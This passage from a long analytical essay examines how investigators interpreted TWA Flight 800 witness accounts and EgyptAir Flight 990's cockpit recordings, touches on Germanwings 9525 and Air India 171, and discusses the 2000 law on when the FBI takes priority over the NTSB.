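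Distance was an even bigger problem. The group could plot the positions of 591 witnesses, and only seven were within five nautical miles of the aircraft when it exploded. The rest were looking across open water at a light with nothing near it to give a sense of scale. Two people standing in the same place, about 26 miles from the crash site, gave very different estimates of the distance to the light. One said 30 miles and the other said five or six.

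### The argument from sound

Tauss, one of the CIA weapons analysts who worked on the case, describes that work in *The Crash of TWA Flight 800*. The FBI asked for help because foreign terrorists might have been involved, and the CIA responded within a day of the crash. The analysts eventually reviewed FBI summaries of 244 witness accounts. They sent their conclusion to Kallstrom on 28 March 1997.

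The cockpit voice recorder picked up a fraction of a second of loud noise before it and the flight data recorder stopped. The CIA's analysts took this noise to be the first explosion, and they knew from the flight data and radar where the aircraft was at that moment, so they could work out when the sound had reached any witness whose position they knew. The CIA (1997) compared the method to counting the seconds between lightning and thunder.

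Suppose a man is standing 16 kilometres from the aircraft when the tank explodes. The light reaches him at once, but the sound travels at about 340 metres a second and takes about 47 seconds. If he looks up because he hears the bang, he sees what is left of the aircraft about to hit the sea.

A woman beside him is already looking up. She sees a flare climb for ten seconds and burst into a fireball, and five seconds later she hears the first bang. The sound took 47 seconds to reach her from the aircraft, so the flare appeared 32 seconds after the first explosion and the fireball 42 seconds after it. The flare therefore cannot have been a missile that caused that explosion. She naturally concludes, however, that she saw the explosion and then heard it. If the fireball had made the bang, the five-second delay would put it about a mile away, and over open water she cannot easily tell that it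 was ten.

The real calculations allowed for the slower speed of sound in the cold air at altitude. They also allowed for wind, which changed the result by less than a second for some important witnesses. The first sound took between 42 and 102 seconds to reach the people who reported hearing something.

Two witnesses were especially useful for timing the break-up. A man in a beachfront condominium heard loud sounds just after the fireballs hit the water. The sound of the first explosion would have taken 49 seconds to reach him, so Tauss and his colleagues concluded that the aircraft had taken about 49 seconds to fall. A man in a small boat, the closest known witness on land or water, saw a wing come off at the moment he heard and felt a concussion. The sound took 42 seconds to reach him, which put the loss of the wing 42 seconds after the explosion. He thought the right wing had broken away,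 while the wreckage showed it was the left, but an infrared sensor on an American satellite detected a large plume of heat just after the time his account implied.

The analysts then sorted the other accounts. They could place an observation late in the break-up if the witness had made it at about the time of the first bang, or within about ten seconds of seeing either the fireball divide or a large fire or cascading flames, which the analysts attributed to fuel from the broken wing. Most of the accounts met at least one of these conditions. The analysts also noticed that several people who were sure they had seen a missile hit an aircraft were puzzled that they had not seen the aircraft first, since it should have been easy to see in the light of the setting sun. This would make sense if the "missile" was the burning aircraft itself.

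The CIA claimed only that the remaining accounts were consistent with a burning aircraft and contained no evidence of a missile. That is a weaker claim, because an account can be consistent with two explanations.

One could object that the bang the witnesses heard may have come from a warhead or some later explosion rather than the tank. Tauss replied that the voice recorder would probably have picked up any earlier blast close to the aircraft. If the bang came from something later, the witnesses were watching even longer after the first explosion than he had calculated, which makes their accounts even weaker evidence of its cause. His argument would also hold if a warhead had caused the first explosion, because it concerns only when people saw things, not what caused the explosion. A missile that nobody noticed would still be possible, and only the wreckage could rule that out.

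### The film

On 18 November 1997, Kallstrom showed the CIA's film, *TWA Flight 800: What did the witnesses see?*, in full at a televised press conference where he announced that the FBI was suspending its criminal investigation. The analysts had worked with animators on the film, and for some scenes they had filmed backgrounds from the places where important witnesses had stood.

In the animation, the burning aircraft climbs after the explosion and then falls in flames. The CIA estimated that it rose from 13,800 feet to about 17,000. NTSB and Boeing engineers had told the analysts that the front third of the aircraft, including the cockpit, broke off within a few seconds. The analysts reasoned that losing so much weight at the front tipped the rest of the aircraft nose-up, and it climbed, trailing fire. On this theory, the rising flare that witnesses described was the burning wreck as it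 climbed.

Critics attacked the climb more readily than any other part of the film, but the sound delays show that most witnesses were watching after the first explosion, however high the wreck went. The CIA needed the climb to explain why the light seemed to go up, but it explains only a small rise, not a light that came up from the sea. Someone ten nautical miles away would have seen the light go from about 13 degrees above the horizon to about 16, roughly the width of two fingers at arm's length.

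In a 1998 television interview that Tauss quotes, Kallstrom said that all 244 witnesses had seen events that happened after the tank blew up. The analysts had claimed to demonstrate this only for the majority, and had called their sequence of events "postulated", a caution that is hard to convey in an animation.

### What the NTSB found

The Board's own simulations of the flight path supported the CIA on the main points. In them, the wreck climbed, though less steeply than the CIA had thought, and stayed in the air for about as long. The two agencies disagreed most about when the first fireball appeared.

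| Time after the tank exploded, or height | CIA | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Nose breaks away | 2 to 4 seconds | about 3 to 5 seconds |
| Highest point | about 17,000 feet | 15,537 to 16,678 feet |
| First fireball | about 15 seconds | about 34 seconds |
| Wreck hits the water | about 50 seconds | 47 to 54 seconds |

The Board took its figure of 34 seconds from a radio call. The captain of an Eastwind Airlines flight was watching what he took for another aircraft's landing light. He switched on his own lights, and the other aircraft "exploded into a very large ball of flames". He reported this to air traffic control 38 seconds after the recorders on Flight 800 had stopped, and the Board allowed him about four seconds to react. In 1999 he told investigators that he had waited about ten seconds before calling, which would put the fireball a little earlier but still well after the first explosion.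 This evidence does not depend on the speed of sound, so it is a useful independent check on the CIA's reasoning. It also helps to explain why no known witness saw the first explosion, since according to the Board the centre tank held too little fuel to make a large fire when it burst.

The Board's later time for the fireball gives the argument more room for error. On the CIA's timing, anyone who watched a streak for more than 15 seconds before the first fireball must have started watching before the tank exploded, whereas the Board's timing allows a streak that began after the explosion to last more than 30 seconds. But the later time fits the account of one of the CIA's best witnesses less well. From a bridge at Westhampton Beach, he saw a white light for about 15 seconds, then a fireball two or three seconds after it vanished. If the Board is right, about twice as much time passed as he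 thought. Both agencies used houses he picked out as landmarks to work out where he was looking, and found that the light first appeared roughly where Flight 800 was when it exploded.

The Suffolk County police had done similar work in July 1996, taking witnesses back to where they had stood and recording the direction where each had seen the light. The police proposed two places where the FBI should search for evidence of a missile. When the NTSB plotted the 11 sight lines, seven crossed the area where most of the wreckage had come down and two passed just north of it, which suggested that these witnesses had seen the last part of the fall.

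In April 2000 the Board also tested what a missile would look like. Its staff had shoulder-launched missiles fired at dusk from an air force base in Florida and posted observers up to 14 nautical miles away. Only three of the nine countdowns ended in a launch, so the observers never knew whether to expect one. They all saw every launch, and they also reported something four times when no missile had gone up. The missile appeared as a bright light rising for seven or eight seconds, then went dark as it coasted for about the same time. The observers knew where to look, so the test cannot show that a diner on a restaurant terrace would have noticed a missile. But it does show that a witness to an attack should have described a fast light climbing steeply, usually followed by a gap of several seconds, and then a slower light moving sideways and turning into a fireball. None of the 736 accounts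 contained that sequence, although agents left out some details and may have omitted parts of it.

The Board suggested several explanations for the 56 accounts that did not fit. Some people on Long Island were looking south-west as the aircraft flew almost towards them, which can make a light seem to rise. A light seen beyond a house against empty sky tends to look about as far away as the house, and therefore lower than it is. Of the 38 people who reported a near-vertical streak, 13 were in vehicles or boats and one was paddling a surfboard, and an observer's own movement can make a distant light seem to move. Others may have seen distress flares fired from fishing boats after the crash and remembered them as coming before it.

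Each of these effects is plausible, but the Board could not show which one applied to which witness. It argued that because the wreckage ruled out a missile, the witnesses "must have been observing something other than a missile". Starting with the wreckage was sensible, though a witness could feel that investigators had made up their minds before listening to him. In 2014 the Board considered 20 more FBI witness summaries that petitioners had sent. Eight mentioned a rising light, and three of those placed its origin at the ground, the horizon or the sea. Even if all 20 came from new witnesses, the share of streak accounts in which the light began at the surface or the horizon would rise only from 9.7 to 10.5 per cent.

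### Why the film failed to persuade some witnesses

One complaint was that the CIA had explained what witnesses saw without talking to them. Tauss lists the analysts' sources as FBI summaries, along with radar, weather, satellite and recorder data. He also describes visits to places where witnesses had stood, but he lists no CIA interviews. *Third Declaration of Terry N. Buroker*, a CIA court filing, confirms that the agency relied mainly on material from the FBI. The FBI also gave the CIA only some of the papers that the NTSB later received.

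This matters much less for the timing than for the accounts of a light rising from the surface. To calculate a delay, an analyst needs to know where a witness stood and roughly how long after the fireball he heard the bang, and an error of a few seconds makes little difference when the delay is 40 seconds or more. The accounts of a rising light depend on exactly what the person saw first. Two CIA analysts met the Board's witness group in April 1999. Afterwards The Village Voice's *Flight 800's Last Stage* complained that the analysts could explain flares rising from the horizon only by saying that the witnesses must have been mistaken. The analysts also told the group that FBI agents had carefully questioned one witness again and established that the streak he reported was already in mid-flight when he first saw it. The Board never received any record of that interview.

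Some witnesses disagreed publicly with the CIA's account. The Village Voice's *Still Bearing Witness* describes a hotel meeting where independent researchers questioned witnesses to try to show that the CIA's flight path was false. Only one of the witnesses there had spoken to the NTSB. A National Guard helicopter pilot who had seen the streak and the fireball told the NTSB's first witness group in January 1997 that nothing about the object had suggested a missile to him. He later told reporters that he believed it was one. The NTSB cited such changes as a reason to be cautious about witnesses' memories. The pilot may, however, have remembered the same sight and changed his mind about what it was.

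Kallstrom had tried not to offend the witnesses. "We don't question their reports; nobody made up stories," he said at the press conference, according to The Village Voice. But the film contradicted witnesses who reported seeing a light come up from the sea. Nobody outside the government could check the film against the witnesses' accounts, because the FBI did not release publishable copies of them to the Board for another five months. Three weeks after the film was shown, the FBI had the Board leave the eyewitnesses out of its hearing.

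Many people also found it odd that an intelligence agency was explaining an air crash off Long Island. The CIA's legal justification was that the law allowed it to help the FBI with a case that might involve international terrorism. Buroker added that the agency's task was to determine "what the eyewitnesses saw, not what happened to the aircraft". But the analysts could hardly determine what the eyewitnesses saw without working out what happened to the aircraft, and the CIA's film showed how a Boeing 747 had broken up. Explaining the breakup was the NTSB's job, but the Board could not have done it in the same way in November 1997 because it did not have a full set of the eyewitness accounts.

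According to GAO's summary of complaints by senior NTSB officials, the FBI also kept the CIA's report from the NTSB. GAO did not record how long the FBI withheld it. The CIA analysts had used the NTSB's own findings about the voice recorder and the loss of the nose. If NTSB engineers had received the report in the spring of 1997, they could have checked the climb to 17,000 feet before the FBI showed it on television.

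## EgyptAir Flight 990, 1999 to 2002: a pilot's deliberate act as crime or accident

The NTSB was still working on its TWA 800 report when EgyptAir Flight 990, another airliner from Kennedy airport, fell into the Atlantic. The Boeing 767, bound for Cairo, took off at about 1.20 a.m. on 31 October 1999 and crashed half an hour later, 60 miles south of Nantucket, Massachusetts, killing all 217 people on board. Within about two weeks investigators suspected one of the pilots, but the FBI never took over the case.

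### Why the NTSB investigated an Egyptian aircraft

The aircraft crashed in international waters. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes a country responsible for investigating crashes on its own territory, and the country that registered the aircraft responsible for crashes outside any country's territory. The investigation was therefore Egypt's at first, according to the NTSB (2002). Annex 13 also lets a country delegate the work, and on the day of the crash Egypt asked the NTSB to take over, because the wreckage lay under 250 feet of water off the American coast and Egypt did not have the means to raise it. Jim Hall, still the Board's chairman, put the cost of recovery at about $100,000 a day, according to USIS Washington File's *NTSB Hall's Statement on Egyptair Salvage Effort* (1999), a U.S. government bulletin.

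Egypt still took part in the investigation. Its civil aviation authority appointed an accredited representative, the official who represents a country in an inquiry that another country runs, and EgyptAir supplied a technical adviser. The FAA, Boeing and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, joined as parties, and the FBI assisted.

Annex 13 exists to prevent accidents, and its instructions for a suspected crime are short. Hall read out the relevant paragraph at a press conference reproduced in USIS Washington File's *Air Safety Board Chief Criticizes US and Egyptian Media Coverage* (1999). An investigator who suspects "an act of unlawful interference" must ensure that the aviation security authorities of the country concerned are told immediately. The paragraph does not specify who should lead the investigation after that. Egypt had asked for what Hall called the "civil investigation" and probably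 had not expected it to become a criminal one under the FBI.

### What the recorders showed

The U.S. Navy recovered both flight recorders within days, long before anyone raised most of the wreckage. The following account comes from the NTSB's final report, *EgyptAir Flight 990, Boeing 767-366ER, SU-GAP* (2002).

The flight carried two crews because it was due to last ten hours. The first crew customarily flew for three or four hours before the relief crew took over. But about 20 minutes after takeoff the relief first officer, a 59-year-old former chief flight instructor with more than 5,000 hours on the 767, offered to take the right-hand seat. The first officer in that seat was surprised and resisted a little, then agreed. At 1.48 a.m. the captain left for the toilet "before it gets crowded". The Board concluded that the relief first officer was then alone for nearly two minutes. The microphones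 picked up no other voice, and a second pilot is unlikely to have stayed silent during what followed.

About 11 seconds after the captain left, someone spoke three syllables that the transcription group never agreed on. Four Arabic speakers thought they heard something like "control it", one English speaker heard something like "hydraulic", and the other five members could not make them out. Ten seconds later the relief first officer said quietly, in Arabic, *Tawakkalt ala Allah*, which the Board translated as "I rely on God".

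At 1:49:45 the autopilot disconnected. A 767's autopilot sets off a siren if it fails, but a pilot can disconnect it silently by clicking a button on the control yoke twice within half a second. The recorder picked up no siren. The aircraft flew level for about eight more seconds, then the throttles moved back to idle, more than twice as fast as the automatic throttle could have moved them, and further than it could. A second later the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose, moved sharply nose-down. The dive was so abrupt that everyone on board became nearly weightless. The relief first officer kept repeating the phrase, eleven times in all.

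The captain returned about twelve seconds into the dive and asked, "What's happening?" He got no answer. Nine seconds later the elevators began to move nose-up, probably because he was pulling on his control column. Then the left elevator moved up and the right one moved down. On a 767 the captain's column drives the left elevator and the first officer's drives the right. The two sides normally move together, but if the pilots push and pull against each other hard enough, the connection between the columns gives way and each column moves only its own elevator.

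Within two seconds of this split, the fuel control levers moved to cutoff and both engines began to stop. The levers have a spring-loaded lock, so a pilot has to lift each one before it will move. The captain pushed the throttles forward, got no power, and asked, "Did you shut the engine(s)?" The relief first officer's only reply was "It's shut." The captain was still telling him to "pull with me" when the recorders lost power. Radar tracked the aircraft as it climbed to about 25,000 feet without engine power and then fell into the sea.

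### The disputed phrase

Investigators first translated the Arabic phrase as "I place my fate in the hands of God", which sounds like a man's last words, but they later changed the translation. EgyptAir and the Egyptian authority told the Board in April 2000 that ordinary Egyptians use the phrase every day to ask for God's help with whatever they are about to do.

By then, news reports around the world had carried a much worse version, in which the pilot said, "I made my decision now. I put my faith in God's hands." According to PBS (1999), the Associated Press quoted a government official on 19 November who said that the first sentence was not on the recording and that the story seemed to have come from confusion among investigators. Hall complained of a "virtual cyclone of speculation" and would not release any of the transcript, which the law did not yet allow.

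If the Egyptian explanation is right, the words reveal almost nothing about the man's purpose, because he could have said them before any act. The Board gave more weight to when and how he said them. He began 74 seconds before the dive, when neither recorder showed any fault, and his voice showed no significant increase in stress. The captain's voice, by contrast, rose about 65 per cent in pitch between routine flight and his last appeals. A calm voice is uncertain evidence, because people react to fear differently. The man's silence when the captain asked what was happening and his failure to try to pull up are harder to explain.

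### The plan to bring in the FBI

On Monday 15 November, Hall met the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, and told him that the crash might be the result of a deliberate act. Hall told reporters that the Board was trying to decide whether the investigation should "remain under the leadership" of the NTSB (Voice of America, 1999). The next day the White House said it expected the FBI to take over, according to another Voice of America report, *Egypt Air Investigation Update* (Simeone, 1999). Late that day, however, Hall announced that Egypt wanted more of its own experts to study the voice recording first. He had met Freeh again, and Salon (1999) reported that Freeh agreed to wait until the Egyptians had reviewed the material.

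Egyptian officials called the suspicion of sabotage a rush to judgement. They also had other reasons to resist it. Simeone noted in *Egypt Air Investigation* (1999) that the case could bring lawsuits, damage the national airline and hurt tourism. But these interests did not make their request unreasonable. The recording was almost entirely in Arabic, American officials were leaking their own versions of it, and at least one widely quoted sentence was false.

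The Board's manual gave a criminal investigation precedence "in obvious cases of sabotage, murder, or other crimes". On 19 November, Hall explained that the Egyptian authorities, the Board and the FBI had agreed that they needed to do more work before reaching the threshold for asking the FBI to lead. He hoped to reach it together with the Egyptians, but insisted that "the buck stops here". "Obvious" was a vague standard, and Congress adopted a statutory test a year later.

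By this account, Hall made the decision, with Freeh's agreement, after Egypt had objected. The Middle East Forum (1999), an advocacy group, claimed in its newsletter that President Clinton had blocked the transfer, reportedly at the request of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak. Hall mentioned no such order, and the White House had said publicly that it expected the transfer to go ahead. Clinton may have intervened privately, but the newsletter's claim is weak evidence that he did.

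The FBI could investigate the crew's lives without leading the inquiry. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (*FBI Playing Key Role in EgyptAir Crash Inquiry*) that the Bureau was better off with the NTSB in the lead, at least for the time being, because Egyptian protests against an openly criminal investigation could have hindered its work. The Middle East Forum reported that two FBI agents had arrived in Cairo on 19 November, as part of a team of seven, to look into the crew's backgrounds. In December Freeh visited the salvage ship and called his role "supportive", while 34 FBI bomb and evidence technicians worked on the recovery. The FBI, the NTSB and the Navy shared a command post.

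Oddly, the NTSB kept the lead on EgyptAir 990 even though its own chairman suspected a crime, while the FBI had led the TWA 800 investigation without finding evidence of one. Much of the difference was due to Egypt, which had delegated the investigation and whose help the Americans needed with the recording and with interviews in Cairo. The Senate's hearing on the Calverton hangar only six months earlier may also have made the FBI more willing to take second place.

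The case for a handoff remained after November. On 10 December the NTSB (1999) announced that it had detected no sounds on the recording consistent with mechanical failure or an explosion. But the NTSB led the investigation to the end. In January the NTSB (2000) agreed with the Egyptian authority on a joint plan for further study, including flight simulations and a review of the 767's elevators.

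### Two explanations of the dive

The Board adopted its report on 13 March 2002. It found that the probable cause was the aircraft's departure from normal cruise flight and impact with the ocean "as a result of the relief first officer's flight control inputs". It did not determine the reason for his actions.

The Egyptian team rejected this and argued that the elevators had failed. In a 200-page analysis quoted by the aviation journalist Learmount, the team said that the failure of two power control actuators was "consistent with the known and predicted behaviour of the aircraft". Three of these hydraulic devices move the elevator on each side. If two on the same side jam, they can overpower the third and force the elevator down.

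Some physical evidence supported the theory. One recovered actuator had a sheared pin and a spring coil out of place. At Egypt's request, investigators also interviewed an EgyptAir captain who had flown the same aircraft the day before the crash. He said its autopilot had been "hunting" for the correct descent path on the approach to Los Angeles. That might explain why a pilot would distrust the autopilot, though the recorders showed no sign that it malfunctioned over the Atlantic.

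The Board tested the theory mainly by working out how a failed elevator would have moved and comparing this with the flight data.

| | If two actuators on one side had failed | What the recorder shows |
|---|---|---|
| First movement | Failed elevator drops to about 6 degrees nose-down | Both elevators drop to about 3.6 degrees |
| As speed increases | Failed elevator stays at a limit set by the air pressing on it | Both elevators repeatedly move well away from that limit |
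| When a pilot pulls back | Only the healthy elevator responds | Both elevators begin to rise together |

The first row alone counts strongly against a failed elevator. For one to have stopped at 3.6 degrees, the Board's estimate of the aerodynamic forces would have had to be wrong by about 79 per cent, even though flight tests had confirmed the figures at those speeds. The Board also considered a jammed and broken control cable. One version of that failure matched the elevators' first positions, but only for a few seconds.

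The displaced coil in the damaged actuator had left no marks of a jam, and the gap around it was too wide for it to have caused one. An actuator that had jammed before the dive would also have pulled the two elevators further out of line than the recorder showed. Because most of the linkages had broken in the impact or the salvage, the Board conceded that it could not rule out a jam from the wreckage alone, and its case depended on the flight data.

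In a second set of tests, pilots from Boeing, EgyptAir, the FAA and the Board flew the failures in a simulator to see whether a pilot could have recovered. They consistently regained control, even when only one of them was pulling back on the controls. The simulator could not reproduce weightlessness, and it belonged to Boeing, which had an interest in clearing its aircraft. But neither objection affects the comparison of elevator movements. A mechanical fault does not explain why nobody tried to raise the nose in the real dive until after the captain returned.

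Egypt's claim that a double failure was "consistent with" the flight data looks weak beside these results. The Board published the Egyptian response as an attachment to its report, but this did not bring the two sides closer. Learmount found that they agreed only on the aircraft's flight path and predicted that they would never agree on the cause.

### Does "deliberate" require a motive?

The Board found that the relief first officer pulled back the throttles, put the plane into a dive and cut off the fuel. It also found that he pushed the controls forward while the captain urged him to pull back. The Board reached no conclusion about his "intent" or "motivation", and it calls the crash an accident throughout its report.

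American criminal law distinguishes intent from motive. A prosecutor charging a surviving pilot with murder would have to prove that he meant to crash, but not why. A jury can infer intent from actions, and the Board's findings make that inference strong, though a defence lawyer could have tried to explain some of the actions innocently. For example, the engines' oil pressure warnings came on in near-weightlessness, and a pilot who thought the engines had failed might cut the fuel to restart them. But the throttles had gone to idle before any warning came on.

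Evidence of a motive would still have helped persuade a jury that the crash was deliberate. In February 2000 an EgyptAir captain seeking asylum in Britain claimed that the relief first officer had taken revenge on an airline executive who was on board. EgyptAir dismissed the story. Detectives, who can question colleagues and search homes, would normally investigate such a claim before a court tested it. But the relief first officer was dead, so there would be no trial. The only detailed public finding came from an agency that did not need to prove anybody's guilt.

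The Board's caution about motive is easy to defend as a division of labour, but it is less useful for preventing another crash, because the remedy may depend on why the pilot acted. A pilot with an untreated illness calls for different precautions from one with a grudge. In April 2000 the Board asked the FAA to require video recorders in cockpits, and two years later it still rated the FAA's response unacceptable. A video might have settled the dispute with Egypt over who moved the controls, but it could not have shown the reason.

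### Germanwings Flight 9525

French investigators went further in 2015. On 24 March that year, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into the Alps, killing all 150 people on board. In France, a prosecutor runs a judicial inquiry alongside the safety investigation. Two days after the crash, the Marseille prosecutor, Brice Robin, announced that he had concluded from the cockpit recording that the co-pilot destroyed the aircraft deliberately. He said he did not yet know why.

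The French safety bureau, the BEA, also called the act deliberate in its final report a year later, and said that the co-pilot had planned it to kill himself. The BEA had evidence that the NTSB lacked. The co-pilot had rehearsed on the previous flight by briefly selecting very low altitudes, and two weeks before the crash a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment, which he hid from his employer. His state of mind was central to the BEA's safety work because it led to recommendations on pilots' medical checks and on when doctors should break confidentiality. The case suggests that a safety agency can make a finding about intent without acting as a prosecutor, if the evidence is good enough and the finding helps to prevent another crash.

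### Air India Flight 171

The evidence is much thinner for Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed just after leaving Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau issued a preliminary report a month later. About three seconds after takeoff, both engines' fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart (*Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?*, Hindustan Times, 2026). Someone moved them back within 10 to 14 seconds, but the aircraft was too low for the engines to recover.

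According to TRT World's *Air India jet fuel cut off moments before crash that killed 260*, the report said that one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The Hindustan Times took this exchange to suggest that the cutoff may have been unintentional. The denial is weak evidence either way, because a pilot who had moved the switches on purpose might also deny it. Investigators also cannot identify the pilot by elimination, as the NTSB did, because both men were in their seats.

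The preliminary report also mentioned a 2018 FAA bulletin warning that the locks on such switches could be disengaged, which would make the switches easier to move by accident. Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections, which were voluntary. On 29 July 2026 the Indian government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the switches' locking mechanism, according to the news agency IANS in *Air India Crash* (2026). The whole thrust control module was still being examined at the manufacturer's plant in Seattle.

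That finding makes an accidental slip less likely, but it does not establish that a pilot moved the switches, let alone that he meant to crash the aircraft. The government said the final report was in its last stages. In June, as the first anniversary approached, Ryan (2026) had reported in *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* that analysis of the engines was still under way. On 3 August the German aviation site aero.de noted in *Indien* (2026) that there was still no full report.

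## The 2000 law on when the FBI takes over from the NTSB

When Jim Hall and Louis Freeh discussed handing the EgyptAir 990 investigation to the FBI in November 1999, no statute specified when the FBI should take over from the NTSB. Congress set a rule in section 6 of the *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 2000*, which President Clinton signed on 1 November 2000. Section 6 still governs the handoff, and Congress has since made only minor changes to it.

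### Who decides, and on what test

The Attorney General decides whether "circumstances reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. He or she heads the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, and must consult the chairman of the NTSB but does not need the chairman's agreement. If the Attorney General decides that they do and notifies the Board, the Board "shall relinquish investigative priority" to the FBI, and the law gives the Board no way to refuse.

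When the FBI takes over, the Board can still investigate but no longer has priority. If the law had existed in 1996 and the Attorney General had used it, Michael Marx and Henry Hughes could have kept working in the Calverton hangar, but the FBI would have had a legal right to examine each piece of wreckage first and to decide on the tests.

The words "may have" set a low threshold. The Attorney General needs only reasonable grounds to think a crime possible, not likely. The word "intentional" narrows the test by excluding crashes caused by negligence, even criminal negligence. It is less clear whether the test covers a crash in which a part fails after a mechanic knowingly signed for an inspection of it that he never did. He committed a crime on purpose, but lawyers could dispute whether the false signature caused the crash.

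The Senate committee had complained about inquiries of roughly that kind. In the ValuJet case, prosecutors charged a maintenance company over oxygen generators that burned in the aircraft's hold, but nobody accused it of meaning to destroy the aircraft. In such a case, the NTSB probably keeps its priority while prosecutors investigate separately.

A separate duty to preserve evidence has an even lower threshold. If a federal law enforcement agency suspects an intentional crime and notifies the NTSB, the NTSB must work with that agency to preserve evidence of the crime, but it still leads the investigation. An earlier House bill would have let any law enforcement agency trigger this duty, but the final text limits it to federal agencies. The law does not require the FBI to preserve evidence that matters only for safety, although Hughes complained that FBI agents at Calverton had let evidence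 rot or thrown it away.

The 2000 law did not change the older duty to share information. The NTSB and other agencies must still exchange "appropriate information" in a timely manner, whichever agency has priority. That duty was already in force when Kallstrom told ATF that he did not want the NTSB to have ATF's report on the fuel tank.

Section 2 of the act settled the argument about whether a bombing is an "accident" by making the term cover damage to vehicles or pipelines "regardless of whether the initiating event is accidental or otherwise". The NTSB therefore has priority until the Attorney General acts, even when a bomb has destroyed the aircraft.

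### What Congress was trying to fix

The NTSB, citing TWA 800, had asked for priority even when a crash was deliberate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepted the wider definition of an accident but added the exception for suspected crimes, which it had negotiated with the NTSB and the FBI.

The committee's report is hard to reconcile with the law it describes. In it, the committee urged the agencies to agree on procedures that would keep the NTSB in "a lead role in all future airline accident investigations" and give it "full and immediate access" to whatever a parallel investigation found. The act contains neither provision. The committee also expected the changes "largely to reaffirm current practice". But by custom the FBI had waited until a crime was clear, and under the act it can take over earlier, when a crime is reasonably possible. The NTSB had asked Congress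 to strengthen its priority, but on this point the act left it in a weaker position than custom had.

In return, the NTSB got a formal procedure. On Long Island the FBI had gained control gradually, and nobody had to announce a decision or defend it. Under the 2000 law, a chairman who wants to keep control can tell the FBI that the NTSB is in charge until the Attorney General notifies the NTSB otherwise. This helps only if the chairman and the officials at the scene are willing to insist on keeping control, and by Hughes's account they were not willing in 1996.

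The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation was more concerned with the delays that criminal inquiries caused, but the new law does little about them. The law gives the NTSB priority over investigations by other federal agencies, which does not obviously help against a court order or a state prosecutor.

The House debated the final bill on 17 October 2000, and nobody spoke against it. According to the Congressional Record (2000), Bud Shuster, who chaired the transportation committee, said that the NTSB would come first "except in very limited cases". John Duncan, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, said that the Board would turn an investigation over when "a criminal act may be involved". Duncan's description is closer to the bill's text and covers many more cases than Shuster's. James Oberstar said TWA 800 had shown that accident scenes can be chaotic and that the agencies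 must coordinate properly. None of the speakers discussed what should happen if the FBI took over and the suspicion of a crime then faded, as had happened at Calverton.

### The test applied to TWA 800

The weakness of the law shows if one applies it to three dates in the TWA investigation.

The test does not settle whether the FBI would have taken over on the night of the crash. An Attorney General could have decided that the resemblance to Pan Am 103 and the trial of Ramzi Yousef were reason enough. But neither was evidence from the aircraft itself, and similar reasoning would give the FBI the investigation of almost any airliner that blew up in flight for no known reason. The duty to preserve evidence would clearly have applied, because the FBI already suspected a crime and needed only to notify the Board. That might have been enough for the first few days. The NTSB could have stayed in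 charge while letting chemists swab the wreckage before anyone cleaned it and keeping the custody records a prosecutor would need.

By 13 August, the evidence would clearly have met the law's test. The FBI could not conclude that a bomb had destroyed the aircraft, but the Attorney General would have needed to find only that one might have. The three finds of explosive residue, which nobody could yet explain, were reasonable evidence for that. William Tobin's argument from the metal made a bomb less likely, but it could not exclude one while much of the wreckage was still on the sea floor.

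By mid-September, when the bomb technicians and metallurgists agreed that they saw no bomb or missile damage, an Attorney General looking at the case for the first time would have had much weaker grounds for giving the investigation to the FBI. The witnesses, the missing wreckage and the possibility of a warhead that burst nearby would still have supported doing so, but the FBI probably would not have taken over at that date.

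By then, though, the FBI would have had priority for a month, and the law does not require anyone to apply the test again. If the law had been in force, a sound decision in August 1996 could have given the FBI legal control until it ended its active investigation fifteen months later.

### What the law leaves out

The act contains no procedure for returning priority to the NTSB. The Attorney General could presumably return it by writing to the Board, since nothing in the text forbids this, but no deadline or review requires the Attorney General to consider doing so. Congress could have made a handoff expire after, say, sixty days unless the Attorney General renewed it. Renewal would have been a small burden on the FBI in a real bombing, where evidence tends to accumulate. Had such a rule applied to TWA Flight 800, the FBI would have had to justify its position at Calverton by October 1996.

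The act also does not specify who keeps the wreckage after a handoff, who briefs the public, or whether the NTSB can copy photographs and test results. The NTSB can do little with its authority to continue investigating if another agency has the parts and the negatives. Most of the disputes at Calverton were about such things.

A later federal rule on building collapses covers one of the gaps. Under *Priority of investigation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the teams that the National Institute of Standards and Technology sends to find out why a building failed give up priority on almost the same test as in the 2000 law, and the Attorney General again decides. But any criminal act is enough, intentional or not, and a team must also give up priority if state or local authorities open a criminal investigation. This avoids arguments about intent, but makes it much easier for a criminal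 inquiry to take priority over the engineers' investigation.

### The 1977 agreement

Congress left the practical details to the two agencies, giving them a year in the 2000 act to revise their 1977 agreement. In December 2003, two years after that deadline, Congress ordered them to revise it again and to send copies to committees in both houses. Both orders appear in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. In the second, Congress still called the document "their 1977 agreement", which suggests that the agencies had not replaced it by then, although Congress may have copied its earlier wording. The 2003 order accompanied a change to the rules on helping victims' families, which is the NTSB's job when it leads an investigation.

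It is unclear whether the agencies ever signed a revised agreement. In August 2005 the NTSB trained FBI evidence teams at its centre in Virginia, on a course that covered "accident vs. crime" and unnamed memorandums of understanding between agencies. Some written arrangement therefore probably existed, and the FBI's evidence teams were learning how the Board works before joining it on an investigation. The public has no clear text showing how the two agencies would divide the work.

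The same act ordered the NTSB to revise its agreement with the Coast Guard, and the history of that agreement is much clearer. According to Marine Link's *NTSB and Coast Guard Agree on Rules* (2002), the heads of the two agencies signed a new agreement in September 2002, about ten months late. It let the NTSB choose to lead investigations of accidents that threatened heavy loss of life or major property damage. The agencies replaced it six years later with another *Memorandum of Understanding* (2008).

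### The present rule

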